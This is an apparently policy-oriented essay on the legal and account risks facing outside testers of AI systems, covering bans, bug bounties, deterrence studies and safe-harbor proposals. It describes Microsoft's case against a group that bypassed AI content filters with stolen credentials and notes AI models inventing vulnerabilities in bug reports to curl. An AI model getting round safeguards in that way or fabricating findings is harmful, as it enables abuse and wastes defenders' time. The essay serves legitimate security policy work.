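disclose.io keeps an archive called *Research Threats*, which listed 75 confirmed cases in July 2026, the earliest from 2000. They include voting machines, trains, car locks and a kindergarten's computer system. None of the 75 concerns the testing of an AI system.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only seven entries date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, whereas about 47 researchers in Doe and Whittaker's survey alone had received a legal threat at some point. Most threats evidently never reach the archive, which depends on somebody making them public. It also concentrates on legal threats, while AI companies can simply close an account. (It does have room for other kinds of retaliation. Chase Bank is on the list for cancelling the credit card of a man who had shown it a flaw in its rewards system.)

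An advocate keeps the archive, and some entries use the word "confirmed" loosely. The newest entry is from May 2026, when someone known as Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched Windows flaws and code to exploit them. Microsoft responded with a statement that mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with the police. Many security researchers took this as a threat, but Microsoft later said it did not intend to pursue anyone solely for legitimate research.

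Four computer science students in Malta emailed a company about flaws in its student timetabling app, gave it 90 days to fix them and asked whether they qualified for a bounty. Police searched the homes of three of them. A German court fined a programmer €3,000 after he found and reported customer data exposed by a company's software. Several disputes ended better for the researcher. In 2015, IOActive received a lawyer's letter about its research on a digital lock. It made the threat public and published the research a day later.

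The known sanctions against AI testers are account suspensions. Midjourney suspended the accounts of Reid Southen, the artist who tested its image generator, and Baidu suspended those of the *Masterkey* researchers. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection also suspended accounts, but don't name the people affected. A researcher who hopes to get an account back has good reason to stay quiet, so the public cases are probably a small part of the total.

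The evidence from AI testing is mostly about companies closing testers' accounts, while the evidence about legal threats comes mostly from other kinds of testing. AI testers probably react to a lawyer's letter much as other security researchers do, since they face the same statutes and often come from the same profession. But they may receive such letters less often, because a company that can cut off a tester in seconds has less need of a lawyer.

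### Who leaves

A company's loss depends on how good the departing testers are as well as how many leave. The testers who stay may also differ from those who left in ways unrelated to skill or honesty.

In an experiment by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, two professors and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, wrote to 75 consumer technology companies asking for permission to test a product. The team excluded companies that might never have received the request and exchanges it had to break off, usually because the company wanted a phone call. Of the remaining companies, 13 of the 33 asked by a professor agreed, compared with 2 of the 20 asked by an independent researcher. Among all companies contacted, the rates were 34% and 5%.

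Part of that gap may exist because the professors happened to write to more companies that already had a public policy on reporting flaws (15 of 33, against 3 of 20 for the independent researchers), and such companies seemed more willing to agree. One person's reputation could also have made a difference, since only four people sent the letters. Still, most companies never answered the independent researchers, and their lack of a university affiliation probably had something to do with it.

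Thirteen of the fifteen companies that agreed set conditions. Most wanted advance notice of the researcher's findings, four wanted control over what she published, and two required a non-disclosure agreement.

An independent tester is therefore less likely to get permission, and she has no university lawyer if something goes wrong. This supports Klyman and colleagues' worry about researchers without connections. But connections can make people more cautious. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had trouble finding anyone to send the letters, and two researchers who had agreed withdrew because they feared retribution from companies that they or their staff dealt with regularly. Some of their projects relied on money from such companies, whereas an outsider has no such funding to lose.

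Park and Thomas's interviewees had more bad experiences than good ones with their institutions' lawyers, who, one interviewee said, "are there to protect the university". People who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt safer in industry. Those who hired their own lawyers were overwhelmingly positive about it, according to disclose.io's summary. Sometimes a lawyer's first reply made a company drop its threat. This suggests legal risk favors people who can afford a lawyer or whose employer will pay for one. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, though, self-employed researchers who had received legal threats were about as likely to have consulted a lawyer as employed ones.

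People who are beyond the practical reach of American courts, or who enjoy a fight, can ignore American law whether they mean to report a flaw or sell it. One respondent in 2017 said that companies were "welcome to sue a private person in Russia". If cautious researchers leave the field, those who remain may be more confrontational and less inclined to give a company 90 days before publishing. They would still be honest, so the share of malicious testers in the model would not capture the change.

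The surveys give little idea of what happens to beginners. Only about 6% of the researchers who answered Doe and Whittaker's survey had less than three years' experience, and 62% had at least seven. Veterans have coped with the risk. A student who switched subjects after one frightening letter is unlikely to follow a security newsletter or fill in its survey.

None of these studies measured how good the departing researchers were or what they would have found. They also surveyed people who call themselves researchers, so they can show that honest people hold back but not whether the mix of honest and malicious testers has changed.

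### Data that would answer the question

An AI company could test how legal risk affects researchers by inviting several hundred outside testers who have reported flaws before and randomly assigning them to four groups. The first group would get the ordinary terms. The second would get a precise list of the tests the company already allows and forbids, with nothing newly permitted. The third would get the list and a written promise that the company would not sue them for good-faith testing. The fourth would get the list, the same promise, and a promise to leave their accounts open.

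If the second group tested noticeably more than the first, uncertainty about the company's rules was holding people back. A jump only in the third group would point to fear of a lawsuit, and a jump only in the fourth to fear of a ban. Because the company would already know how many valid flaws each person had reported, it could also see whether the extra testers were any good. (The trial would say little about criminal law, since a company can't promise that prosecutors will stay away.)

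Repeating the 2017 permission experiment with AI developers would be cheaper. Researchers could send the same request under the names of professors, students and hobbyists in several countries, this time with each group writing to similar companies.

Neither of these would reach people who have already left. To include them, researchers would have to recruit testers early in their careers, follow them for several years and keep contacting those who stop. Asking why they stopped is not very reliable, because people often give up a project for several reasons and may not know which one decided it. Recording events as they happen, such as a ban or a refusal by a university lawyer, would be more useful than asking about them ten years later.

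AI developers hold the best evidence on whether attackers benefit. When an outsider reports a jailbreak, the company could search its logs for the first time anyone used it. If careful testers are leaving, jailbreaks should be in use for longer before anyone reports them. A longer delay could also mean that attackers had become faster, so the company would need to compare delays before and after a change in its testing rules, ideally alongside those at a rival whose rules stayed the same.

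## How far the law deters malicious actors

Legal risk deters some honest researchers, but it worsens the mix of people testing AI systems only if it deters attackers less. Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught and the severity of the penalty. Online, it also depends on whether authorities can enforce the law in the country where the offender lives.

The attacker in the earlier example faced a 0.3% chance that someone would identify and pursue him. Investigators might, for instance, identify 3% of attackers and get a tenth of those into court. Better detective work raises the share identified, and treaties raise the share of those who reach court. Harsher sentences do less, since doubling the penalty would raise his expected loss from $1,500 to $3,000, and he stands to gain $50,000.

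Several studies have measured how denial-of-service attackers respond to the law. These attackers flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. The offense is cruder than jailbreaking, but outsiders can count the attacks, whereas jailbreaks of a hosted model are mostly visible only to the company that runs it.

### A treaty against computer crime

The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime was the first international legislation on the subject. Its members agree to outlaw computer crimes and to help one another investigate them. In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (2017), Hui, Kim and Wang studied attacks recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. They found that enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by at least 11.8%, but found no similar effect in countries that enforced it with a reservation about international cooperation.

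This suggests that outlawing an attack achieves little if the police can't get help from abroad, although countries that opt out of cooperation may differ from the rest in other ways. The worldwide effect is also smaller than 11.8%, because the treaty displaced some of the crime to countries that hadn't signed, according to Hui's university, HKUST (2017).

Some attackers evidently thought about the law. In 2008, a member of a hacker forum advised, "Never hack without knowing the laws," and added that the laws can sometimes work in a hacker's favor. Hui and colleagues reproduce the thread.

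### Raids on people who sell attacks

Websites called booters sell denial-of-service attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted weekly attacks using decoy machines that booters unknowingly used in attacks. They modeled the normal trend and seasonal pattern from June 2016 to April 2019 and found five periods when attacks fell clearly below it. These periods closely matched known events.

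| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacker forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
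| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Because Collier and colleagues found the drops in attacks first and then matched them to events, some of the matches could be coincidences. The differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States, France, Germany and Poland but not measurably in Russia, where suspects have less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled for four weeks, presumably in revenge.

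The longest effect in the table began with a phone call between an FBI agent and the forum's owner, who then closed the section where booters advertised. The closure made booters harder to find without putting anyone in prison.

In a later, larger campaign, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating, in December 2022, and 13 more domains were seized in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that the first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40% for about six weeks at most, and that the second had very little effect. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the booters, so they had no obvious reason to play down the results.

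Over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but they attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Total attacks fell by much less, so many customers must have found another supplier. Even so, the seizures seem to have deterred buyers more than sellers, although some sellers left the market.

This is surprising, because sellers were much more likely to go to jail. Police in the United States and Britain arrested seven people around the time of the first wave, or about one for every seven booters whose domains the FBI had seized. Customers run a far smaller risk. In December 2016, police forces in 13 countries made 34 arrests in a coordinated action against booter users. A leaked database from vDOS alone listed tens of thousands of users. Even if all 34 had been vDOS customers, that would be fewer than two arrests per thousand. (Police partly choose to leave customers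 alone, because they believe most are minors.)

### Telling people that something is illegal

Many booter customers wrongly believe that buying an attack is legal, according to Vu and colleagues. Researchers can therefore directly test what happens when these customers learn that it is illegal.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. In 2017, attacks on British targets had been growing at about 60% of the American rate, relative to where each started. While the adverts ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing, even as growth in attacks on American targets sped up. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

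The adverts seem to have worked while they ran and for a month or two afterwards. Collier and colleagues call the reduction lasting, but in their data British attacks stayed flat only until August 2018, then rose sharply.

This result complicates the selection model, in which clearer law made no difference to the attacker. Some booter customers weren't sure they were doing anything wrong, and a plain warning was enough to stop them. Some people who jailbreak chatbots for malicious purposes are probably unsure too. A warning that all jailbreaking is illegal might deter them, but it would also deter honest researchers. Most of those researchers would not be deterred by a warning aimed only at people who sell jailbreaks or use them to hurt someone.

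### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

People also sell access to AI services with the safeguards bypassed. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia over one such business, run by a group it calls Storm-2139.

Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the defendants of using stolen customer credentials to access its hosted version of OpenAI's models. They allegedly produced thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities, and sold access to others. Microsoft sued under the CFAA, Section 1201, and federal racketeering and trademark law, and brought two claims under Virginia law. It proposed statutory damages under Section 1201 of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

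The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. The filings became public on January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the site would help the company gather evidence about who was behind the operation and how they made money.

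In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft claimed that its legal action had a "powerful deterrent impact" on the group. Its evidence is that members speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and that suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Some people in the group's channels also published the lawyers' personal details, sometimes with photographs. The emails suggest that the lawsuit frightened some members, but it is unclear whether it deterred the people who published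 the lawyers' details.

In the complaint, Microsoft's lawyers said the defendants would have kept using the stolen credentials after September 2024 if the company hadn't cancelled and replaced them. That was three months before the lawsuit. The lawyers expected the defendants to start again if they got more credentials. Lawyers seeking an injunction have good reason to stress a continuing threat, but their account still makes it hard to credit the lawsuit with ending the abuse.

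Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, mentions no arrests in the Storm-2139 case, though it mentions arrests in others. Investigations into a group that sold phishing kits led to arrests in Nigeria three months after Microsoft seized the group's domains, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of another group to two to three years in prison. So a civil case can end in prison for people overseas when their own country cooperates. American investigations may also still be secret.

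Legal doubts about jailbreaking offered the defendants little protection, because breaking in with stolen credentials supports a strong CFAA claim however a court might classify a jailbreak. But Microsoft also argued that the defendants violated Section 1201 by bypassing its content filters, a few months after Perlmutter had found it unlikely that ordinary jailbreaks violate that section. If a court accepted a broad version of that argument, companies could use it against a researcher testing through her own paid account.

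### What abusers do after a ban

An abuser who loses an account can open another under a false name, go to a rival company, switch to a downloadable model or give up. Organized sellers have good reason to come back because their income depends on it. Microsoft alleged that some members of Storm-2139 had also built ways into the AI services of Google and several other companies. If so, a ban from one company would have ended only part of their business.

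Court records show people continuing to misuse another Microsoft service after the company tried to shut them out. The service certifies that software comes from a trusted source. The legal blog internetcases (2026) reports Microsoft's allegation that two people created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to obtain certificates, which they sold to other criminals. Microsoft revoked over 200 certificates in October 2025 but, according to the blog, a judge noted in May 2026 that this had not stopped them. The case isn't about AI, but the defendants had to get past identity checks, and a banned AI user would have to do the same at a company that checks new customers' identities.

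New accounts are also easy to buy. One Vietnamese group created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, by the company's count, and sold them with tools for getting past Microsoft's checks. After Microsoft seized the group's websites, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. This is one of the larger effects in these cases, and it came from disrupting a seller rather than closing accounts one at a time.

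Casual abusers may give up more easily. When PayPal stopped serving booters, vDOS's customers had to pay in Bitcoin instead. Brunt and colleagues, whose study Collier and colleagues cite, found that only 11% of those who had paid by PayPal switched. Some of the rest may have gone to a competitor, but many people who would pay a few dollars to knock a rival out of an online game probably won't learn to use a cryptocurrency to do it. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun and loses the account might also give up.

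A downloadable model is a good substitute for someone who wants forbidden text or images and doesn't mind which model makes them, but it's useless for stealing data from a hosted agent's other customers. Bans may therefore push the first kind of abuser toward downloadable models, while the second has to come back to the hosted service. A company that sees less abuse after a round of bans can't assume that the people it banned have stopped.

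### Private companies against foreign criminals

The US government has also come to rely on disruption. In 2022 Lawfare, a national security site, described the Justice Department as putting "disruptive capabilities" ahead of long efforts to arrest and extradite people. President Trump went further on August 12, 2026, with a memorandum that lets approved private companies break into foreign criminal groups' systems on the government's behalf, to spy on those systems or damage them.

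Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) reports that officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation under the program, and that a company must put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its agreement. The memorandum gave officials until October 11 to write the detailed procedures, including standards for vetting companies.

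The US government would have much less use for a program that lets private firms run offensive cyber operations if prosecutors could routinely get foreign hackers into court. The program excludes hackers directed by a state, according to Stanciuc's *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (2026), and they are among the hardest attackers to deter. But in its March 2026 executive order, the White House said that foreign states often support criminal groups, according to Orrick's *White House releases cybercrime executive order and strategy document* (2026). Companies may struggle to tell a gang that a government tolerates from one that it directs.

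Even these companies face legal uncertainty under the CFAA. The statute exempts lawful investigations by law enforcement agencies, but Cooley says it is unclear how far this covers a private company working for one. People whose computers a company damages might be able to sue it. The memorandum also can't protect a company from another country's hacking laws. A company with a government contract and a legal department can at least assess these risks, which a graduate student testing a chatbot usually can't.

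### Less deterred, and unevenly so

The law deters most attackers, especially casual ones, though less than it deters researchers. Both the treaty and the more successful police actions reduced attacks. State hackers may be deterred little if at all. Microsoft won a court order against a Chinese espionage group in December 2021, and a court-appointed monitor oversaw the removal of the group's new infrastructure until June 2025.

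Partial deterrence weakens the selection claim without defeating it. In the earlier example, the malicious share rose to 33% because legal risk drove away no attackers. Suppose police action also keeps away 30% of the attackers, the middle of the range that Vu and colleagues measured for their first wave. Then 14 attackers and 40 honest testers remain, and the malicious share is 26%. If the attackers return six weeks later, it goes back to 33%. (The studies count attacks rather than attackers, so this is only a rough translation.)

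The attackers the law fails to deter are also likely to be the more capable ones. If a raid scares off a hundred teenagers but the person who sold them the flaw is back online the next day, others can still buy it. Counting only the number of people deterred would therefore overstate the law's effect.

These reductions followed raids, prosecutions, cooperation between police forces, and adverts that made clear what was illegal. None of them came from leaving the law vague. Protecting good-faith testers would leave all of those tools available against people who steal credentials or commit fraud. Petty sellers of jailbreaks are a harder case, because they might take a loosely worded promise to researchers as permission.

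## What bug bounties show about inviting strangers to test

Software companies have paid strangers to test their products for three decades, so there is a record of who takes part and what goes wrong. Netscape, which made an early web browser, pioneered the practice in 1995, according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023). *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* describes the policy Google published in November 2010, which offered rewards for flaws in public products such as Search and YouTube.

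The US Defense Department ran a trial called Hack the Pentagon in spring 2016. More than 1,400 people registered, about 250 of them sent at least one report, and the department accepted 138 flaws as real and distinct. The trial cost about $150,000, roughly half of which went to the testers. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, said that hiring a firm for the same work would have cost more than $1 million. Testers had to register first and pass a background check before collecting any money, so they weren't complete strangers.

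Many large companies still offered outsiders no official way to report a flaw. The security company Rapid7 (2021) found that nearly 20% of the Fortune 500 had a disclosure program, up from 9% in 2019. These programs explain how to report flaws, but the companies running them don't have to pay people who do so or promise not to sue them.

### Invitations that left testers exposed

Whether testing a system is legal under the CFAA depends mostly on permission, which many bug bounty programs appeared to give but didn't. In *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy*, Elazari (2018) studied the programs' terms and found that companies and bounty platforms often shifted the risk of lawsuits and prosecution onto testers instead of authorizing their access.

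A bug bounty tester may have to accept the bounty's rules, the platform's rules and the product's ordinary terms of service. If the bounty's rules require her to follow the ordinary terms, and those terms ban probing for weaknesses, she breaks the contract by doing what the company invited her to do. A rule that she must obey the law is also unclear, because what the law allows depends on the authorization she hoped the bounty would give her.

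Some programs still don't promise not to sue testers who follow their rules. In June 2026 AT&T offered bounties of $50 to $3,000 without making that promise. It told testers not to violate any law and threatened to seek court orders against them. Elazari still considered bounties a step forward, because they had given more than 120,000 hackers a legal place to sell what they found.

### DJI and Kevin Finisterre

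The Chinese drone maker DJI launched a bug bounty program in August 2017, after the US Army ordered its personnel to stop using the company's drones over security concerns. DJI offered between $100 and $30,000 per flaw (Meyer, 2017, *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots*). But it hadn't specified which of its systems the program covered, according to SecurityWeek.

Kevin Finisterre, a drone researcher, found that DJI had left private encryption keys in code on a public website. Gizmodo reported that he asked DJI whether its bug bounty program covered the company's servers, and by his account DJI said it did. He could access customers' flight logs, passports and driver's licenses, and some of the logs came from government and military accounts. He sent DJI a 31-page report.

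DJI offered Finisterre $30,000 with a contract attached. Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017) reports that the company threatened him with charges under the CFAA and that its final offer included no protection from legal action. He wrote that at least four lawyers had warned him against the agreement, which they thought was "likely crafted in bad faith to silence anyone that signed it". DroneDJ quotes him as saying a lawyer who could make it safe to sign would cost several thousand dollars. He turned down the money and published his story.

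DJI told The Next Web (2017) that it had sent only a draft letter about unauthorized use of the data, and that Finisterre had walked away from standard terms meant to protect confidential information. The company had good reason to care what happened to its customers' passports, but it should have settled its terms before inviting people in. By the time Finisterre saw the contract, he had already accessed the data, so he was negotiating with a company that could accuse him of a crime.

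The contract would have restricted what Finisterre could say and still not have protected him. But publishing without an agreement also left him unprotected, so fear of a lawsuit doesn't fully explain his decision. A company that wants reports from people like him has to promise not to sue and also let them publish eventually.

A formal invitation may not prevent a lawsuit over related work. Corellium, which sells virtual iPhones for security testing, said Apple had approved it for an invitation-only bounty program. Apple sued it for copyright infringement in 2019, according to *Research Threats*. In December 2020, a judge ruled that Corellium's use of Apple's software was fair use, but that the company might still be liable under Section 1201 for bypassing the software's locks. The case is less alarming for individual testers than it sounds, because Apple was objecting to a commercial product,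 not a bug report.

### Standard wording

Lawyers and researchers responded by writing terms that any company could copy. disclose.io grew out of earlier efforts by Elazari, the bounty company Bugcrowd, Dropbox, the Justice Department and others, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*. In October 2022 HackerOne published a standard statement for its customers. The statement authorizes good-faith research and excludes extortion. HackerOne also set out three principles for using it:

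- The protection applies from the start, rather than when the tester accepts terms while submitting a report.
- The company can't decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith.
- The company can't withdraw the protection later.

The first principle would have helped Finisterre most. The second is weaker than it looks, because HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle disagreements and only advises both sides to consult best practices. disclose.io's definition of a safe harbor covers people acting in good faith "as the recipient defines it", so the company decides what counts as good faith.

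disclose.io grades programs on a six-level scale, which it explains in *The disclose.io Maturity Model*. At level 3 a company promises not to take legal action. At level 4 it also authorizes testing explicitly and grants exemptions from anti-hacking laws. The difference matters because a promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors, whereas authorization bears on whether the tester committed an offense at all. Meta's bounty terms do both. They authorize testing of listed products under the CFAA, rule out Section 1201 claims and waive any conflicting terms of service. No company can make these promises on behalf of another company whose servers a tester happens to reach.

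The share of programs that now carry such wording is hard to estimate. disclose.io says most fall far short of a safe harbor. On one alphabetical page of its directory, *VDP Programs*, only 2 of 25 entries include a promise not to take legal action, and none authorizes testing. But that page is a poor sample because it lists mostly small websites, and nobody seems to have checked the two entries that give "user@example.com" as their contact address. The share is probably much higher on HackerOne, which now turns its statement on by default for new programs and offers a separate version for AI (HackerOne).

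Governments have started recommending safe harbor language too. According to disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), five agencies from the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands included it in a joint guide to running disclosure programs, published in July 2026.

### What bounty hunters say they want

Akgul and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether testers care about legal wording. They asked 56 bounty hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24.

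Legal safe harbor ranked fourth among ten benefits of bounty work, behind money, learning and enjoyment. It ranked fifth among fifteen factors in choosing a program, just behind the size of the rewards and familiarity with the technology. The gaps are modest. In the study's statistical model, the chance that a hunter rates one factor above another is the first factor's score divided by the sum of both scores. Money scored 0.191 as a benefit and safe harbor 0.118, so a hunter would rate money above safe harbor about 62% of the time.

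Sixteen of the 24 interviewees said that programs without a safe harbor were risky, and six said they wouldn't consider one. Yet the larger group ranked legal threats fifteenth of sixteen challenges, far below slow replies and disputes over rewards. Both findings would make sense if bounty hunters value legal protection but seldom worry about being sued because they mostly work for programs where they already feel safe.

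Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part but couldn't. Those people matter most for adverse selection, and the survey can't show how many of them would join if the wording changed. Elazari, a co-author, is a founding member of disclose.io, but legal threats ranked low in the results, so it is hard to argue that this affiliation tilted them.

HackerOne could test the effect directly. Its customers adopted the standard wording at different times, so it could check whether the numbers of new testers and valid reports changed more at programs that had just adopted it than at programs that hadn't yet. The main difficulty is that companies often rewrite their legal terms when they raise rewards or widen the list of products people may test.

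A company could also lose reports by answering them badly, even if its legal terms were perfect. Two interviewees said they might not report a flaw if they expected an argument over whether it was covered. Another said frustration with a program made exploiting flaws more attractive.

### Permission without money, and money without new permission

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in one of its bug bounty programs from $31,337 to $101,010 and changed little else at the time, which makes the increase a fairly clean test of the effect of money. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the following six months with the previous year and a half. Reports of flaws in the most sensitive systems rose by three a month, and reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Two other Google programs whose rewards hadn't changed saw no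 significant increase.

After Google raised its rewards, the number of new researchers joining each month stayed about the same. A few newcomers were unusually productive, and existing researchers turned to more valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across a flaw while using a product and only need enough money to make reporting worthwhile, while a smaller group of professionals goes where the pay is best. Higher rewards therefore brought Google better reports without widening the group that took part, and there is little reason to expect money alone to bring back people who stay away for legal reasons.

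In November 2016, after the trial, the Defense Department opened a permanent program that authorizes testing of its public websites but pays nothing. The program processed its 50,000th report in March 2024. Nobody knows how many of those reports would have arrived without permission, but many people were evidently willing to test for free once they had it. This approach suits an AI developer that wants more outside testing without running a large bounty.

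### Uber's false bounty

In 2016 hackers stole data on 50 million Uber customers and more than half a million drivers, then demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, was later convicted of two felonies for the cover-up. Above the Law's *Securing The Bounty* calls his case the first criminal prosecution of a chief information security officer.

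The Uber case shows how someone can use the language of good-faith research to disguise a crime. The attackers didn't need to fool Uber, because the company had its own reasons to call them researchers. Uber abused its discretion by treating extortionists as researchers, while DJI abused the same discretion by treating a man who reported a flaw as an intruder.

An appeals court upheld Sullivan's conviction in March 2025 and rejected the argument that Uber could retroactively authorize the hackers' access. The ruling helps stop companies from covering up breaches, but it also means that a researcher who finds a flaw before asking for permission may not be protected from prosecution by a later agreement with the company. Terms that authorize testing in advance avoid this problem.

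Published bounty rules can also make an honest request for payment easier to recognize. When the four students in Malta mentioned a possible bounty and a 90-day deadline in their email, the app company's lawyers advised it to report them to the police as a potential threat. The email would have looked routine under a program with stated rewards and deadlines.

### When reports cost almost nothing to write

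The other, more recent case against openness is curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. About 15% of the security reports its maintainers received used to be valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5% while the number of reports hit a record, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Many of the reports described flaws that an AI model had made up. The volunteers who maintain curl had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven, and they stopped paying bounties in January 2026.

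These reports take longer to reject than ordinary spam. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) explains that readers tend to take fluent, well-organized writing as a sign of credibility. A model can also find a flaw that programmers quietly fixed years ago and present it as new. Checking lists of known flaws won't catch this if nobody listed the flaw.

This is selection in the other direction. Legal risk keeps some careful people from testing, whereas AI tools make bad reports so cheap to produce that almost anyone can send one. Suppose a valid report earns $500. A report that costs 50 cents to generate and has a 1% chance of success earns $5 on average, so sending hundreds is profitable. A careful researcher may need twenty hours to write one good report, which then waits in the same queue for maintainers who have to read everything.

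Bug bounties also resemble Akerlof's used-car market more closely than legal risk does, because a bounty is a price. Maintainers can't easily tell good reports from bad ones, so they lower what they pay, and some of the best researchers then lose interest. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, acknowledged this danger months before he ended the project's bounty. The paper also describes how programs and platforms tried to make submitting bad reports less worthwhile.

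| Program or platform | Rule |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Requires a working demonstration of each flaw |
| Immunefi | Limits newcomers to one report a day until one earns a payment |
| Cantina | Takes a deposit and keeps it if the report is spam |
| Code4rena | Limits how much people with poor track records can submit |
| Bugcrowd | Permanently bans people who mass-submit weak reports |
| Node.js, on HackerOne | Blocks newcomers who have no track record |

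A refundable deposit is the most promising of these because it costs an honest person little. If Cantina's method took $10 from the sender in the example, a report worth $5 on average would no longer be worth sending. Blocking everyone without a track record stops the flood, but it is much cruder because newcomers must first build a reputation somewhere else.

Oyama and colleagues point out that all these rules burden only researchers, because attackers never submit reports. In their model's main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports cost the company nothing, its expected costs would rise by about 9%, because attackers would reach more flaws first. If reading them is expensive enough, stricter rules save the company money overall. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a company that would suffer badly from a breach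 should accept more bad reports than one that wouldn't.

Demanding proof can also create legal risk. GitGuardian, which searches for leaked passwords and keys, reported private keys that companies had exposed. Reviewers closed some of the reports without payment because they wanted proof that the keys could be exploited, which would have required an actual attack. A careful researcher stops at that point but a reckless one may go ahead, so a rule meant to filter out bad reports can favor the people a company least wants to encourage.

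curl still accepts security reports, and ending payment didn't reduce their number. Their quality has since improved so much that Stenberg describes spending hours a day on good ones. Better AI models probably deserve more of the credit than the end of the bounty, since Linux maintainers noticed a similar improvement. Other programs are still struggling. Google paused submissions of product vulnerabilities to its open-source bounty on October 1, 2026, as *Copilot or Culprit* (2026) notes. That study of 120,918 bug reports also found that reports of flaws discovered by AI get less follow-up, so a researcher who uses these tools well may have to work harder to be believed.

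## Safe harbors written for AI testing

Like the Justice Department's charging policy, bug bounty terms often protect only people who look for security flaws, which leaves out much AI testing. A researcher might ask a hiring chatbot to compare two applicants and find that it marks one down for having a foreign name. Such terms may not protect her, because she used the chatbot as any customer would and bypassed no security.

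Companies often exclude such testing on purpose. Google's AI bounty of October 2025 excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still encourages people to report these problems, but doesn't think a bounty is the right way to handle them. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and made-up answers from its policy for assigning CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known software flaws.

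A company can reasonably refuse to pay for jailbreaks, because someone who finds one can reword it a hundred times and ask for a hundred rewards. It can still promise not to sue or ban people who look for them. If that promise appears only in the bounty's terms, it doesn't protect people who look for flaws the bounty doesn't pay for.

### A promise about lawsuits and a promise about accounts

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues drafted two promises that a company could copy into its own policy. Both cover research into any behavior that the company's usage policy forbids, so the hiring researcher would qualify.

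Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research within its published rules. It agrees not to bring claims under Section 1201, treats the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws, and waives any of its terms that forbid the test. If someone else sues the researcher, the company takes steps to make it known that she acted in good faith.

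Longpre and colleagues call this "indemnifying" research, but indemnity normally means covering someone's losses, and the draft doesn't commit the company to paying the researcher's lawyer. In the model above, she would still have to pay D, the cost of defending herself, if a third party sued.

The technical safe harbor protects a researcher's account. The company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts that good-faith researchers use, and to restore any that it suspends by mistake. It also promises not to limit research merely because the results may hurt its interests. Midjourney's treatment of the artist who tested its image generator would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

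In return, the tester must stay within the systems the company lists, report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for an agreed period. She must not disrupt the service or look for other people's data. If she comes across some, she must stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

### Who decides whether a tester acted in good faith

Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of a legal safe harbor to be that the company doesn't have "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. They don't propose another arbiter for lawsuits, and they expect researchers to justify their conduct in court if necessary. A company that disputes a researcher's good faith can therefore still put her through an expensive case.

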